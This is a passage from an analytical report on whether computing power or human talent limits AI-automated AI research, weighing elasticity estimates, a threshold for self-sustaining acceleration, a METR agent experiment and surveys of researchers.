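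The ratio itself may be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much computing as final training, rather than a third as much. The two sources may define research differently, and a constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates. Still, a gap this large shows how little outsiders know about the companies' spending.

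The higher estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but in their model computing becomes a bottleneck when the value is below 1. With a standard error of 0.10, the new estimate is also compatible with a value of exactly 1.

The right version probably differs between types of research. Karpathy's autoresearch always trains for five minutes on one GPU, so its experiments do not need more compute as frontier models grow. If its discoveries also work in large models, a laboratory can replace big experiments with many small ones. Whitfill and Wu allow for this with a multiplier. For example, a company that can learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size can run 1,000 times as many. A fixed multiplier does not change their conclusions about explosive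 growth, but one that rose as AI systems became better at designing small experiments could ease the bottleneck.

### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if people, chips and all other outside inputs stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

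- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both triple each year, which gives a value of 1.
- The response of capability to algorithms is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. They put it at 6.5.
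- The response of research to capability is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the index.

Each additional point therefore has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so replacing the older model with the newer one would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

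To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported and assumed that the gain had been about zero when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, compounded. This is well short of the threshold, which would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

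They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and research output probably rises by less than researchers' productivity, since people are only one input to research. Both points make 9% an overestimate. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and they believe the response has been increasing.

The threshold itself is just as uncertain. Published estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from a factor of 1.5 for small models to a factor of 10 when one counts every stage of development. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and the other values stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. With a factor of 2.5, which the MIT FutureTech experiments suggest for frontier models, the threshold is about 18%, and with 1.5 it is 42%. The calculation shows which measurements matter, but it can't rule out that acceleration has already begun.

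In this model, computing matters mainly because a shortage of chips for experiments weakens the effect of AI capability on research. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI increased the share of its research computing used by AI coding agents 100-fold in six months. This suggests the company finds the agents valuable, but also means they increasingly compete with experiments for the same chips.

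More computing for the agents does not always produce more progress. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. It found the first improvements cheaply, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending on the agent and its test runs. People kept finding improvements at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The result comes from a single run on one task, which many people had already optimized. It fits a pattern in which agents quickly use up the easy improvements, and more attempts at the same level of ability then add little.

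*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this difference directly. Better technology can let the same chips do more AI research work, or it can reduce the share of research tasks that only people can do. If every task is necessary, cheaper AI work on some tasks does not remove the delay caused by the others. The model leaves out bottlenecks in training and experiments, so it describes only when AI labour can replace human labour.

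Computing power can also grow, because better AI models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their economic model and find that it can make progress accelerate even where better algorithms alone would not. They do not estimate the loop's strength, and it works more slowly than a change in software because companies have to build the data centres first. Epoch AI estimates that the largest take about two years to build.

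### What researchers say limits them

In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants named computing as a possible limit on automating AI research in 11 interviews and data in five. Some thought of computing as an engineering problem that more construction would solve, while others expected physical limits to prevent explosive growth. One participant called human time a "massive binding constraint" that would disappear once AI systems could do the work. The counts show how often participants mentioned each constraint, but not which one they considered most important.

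Researchers outside the large companies have little computing power. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a typical respondent in a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more. Companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models in 2024.

Four GPUs would be more than enough for some kinds of meta-learning. They could complete Celo2's meta-training about 21 times a day, although testing the result on language models would take much longer. One search with the system of Sygkounas and colleagues, which used four A100s, would take them almost two weeks, and VeLO's meta-training would take them more than 80 years.

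A shortage of computing power does not prove that more of it would improve research. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) asked researchers in natural language processing how often they thought more computing could make their work more valuable. About 34% answered often or always, another 34% sometimes, and 31% rarely or never. Of those who reported their equipment, 62% had access to fewer than eight GPUs. Many people with modest equipment therefore did not regard it as a constant obstacle, though some may have already chosen topics that suited their machines, for example by giving up large-scale meta-learning for lack of GPUs.

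The 2019 survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* asked experts how unlimited computing would affect the rate of progress in AI. About 51% thought it would at least double the rate, and the other 49% expected a smaller increase or none. In the equal-weights formula above, a limit of two corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, so the answers of the 49% imply that people and ideas would soon become the bottleneck. The experts answered before the recent growth in language models and might answer differently today.

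None of these results directly compares computing with talent. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or twice as much of both. This survey would be cheap, but few managers could answer precisely enough. In the equal-weights formula, doubling one input raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1, and by 46% if it is 2. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate these cases better, but hardly any manager has experience of such a change. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more reliable method, an experiment that gives research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. It would be expensive with human researchers and cheaper with AI agents.
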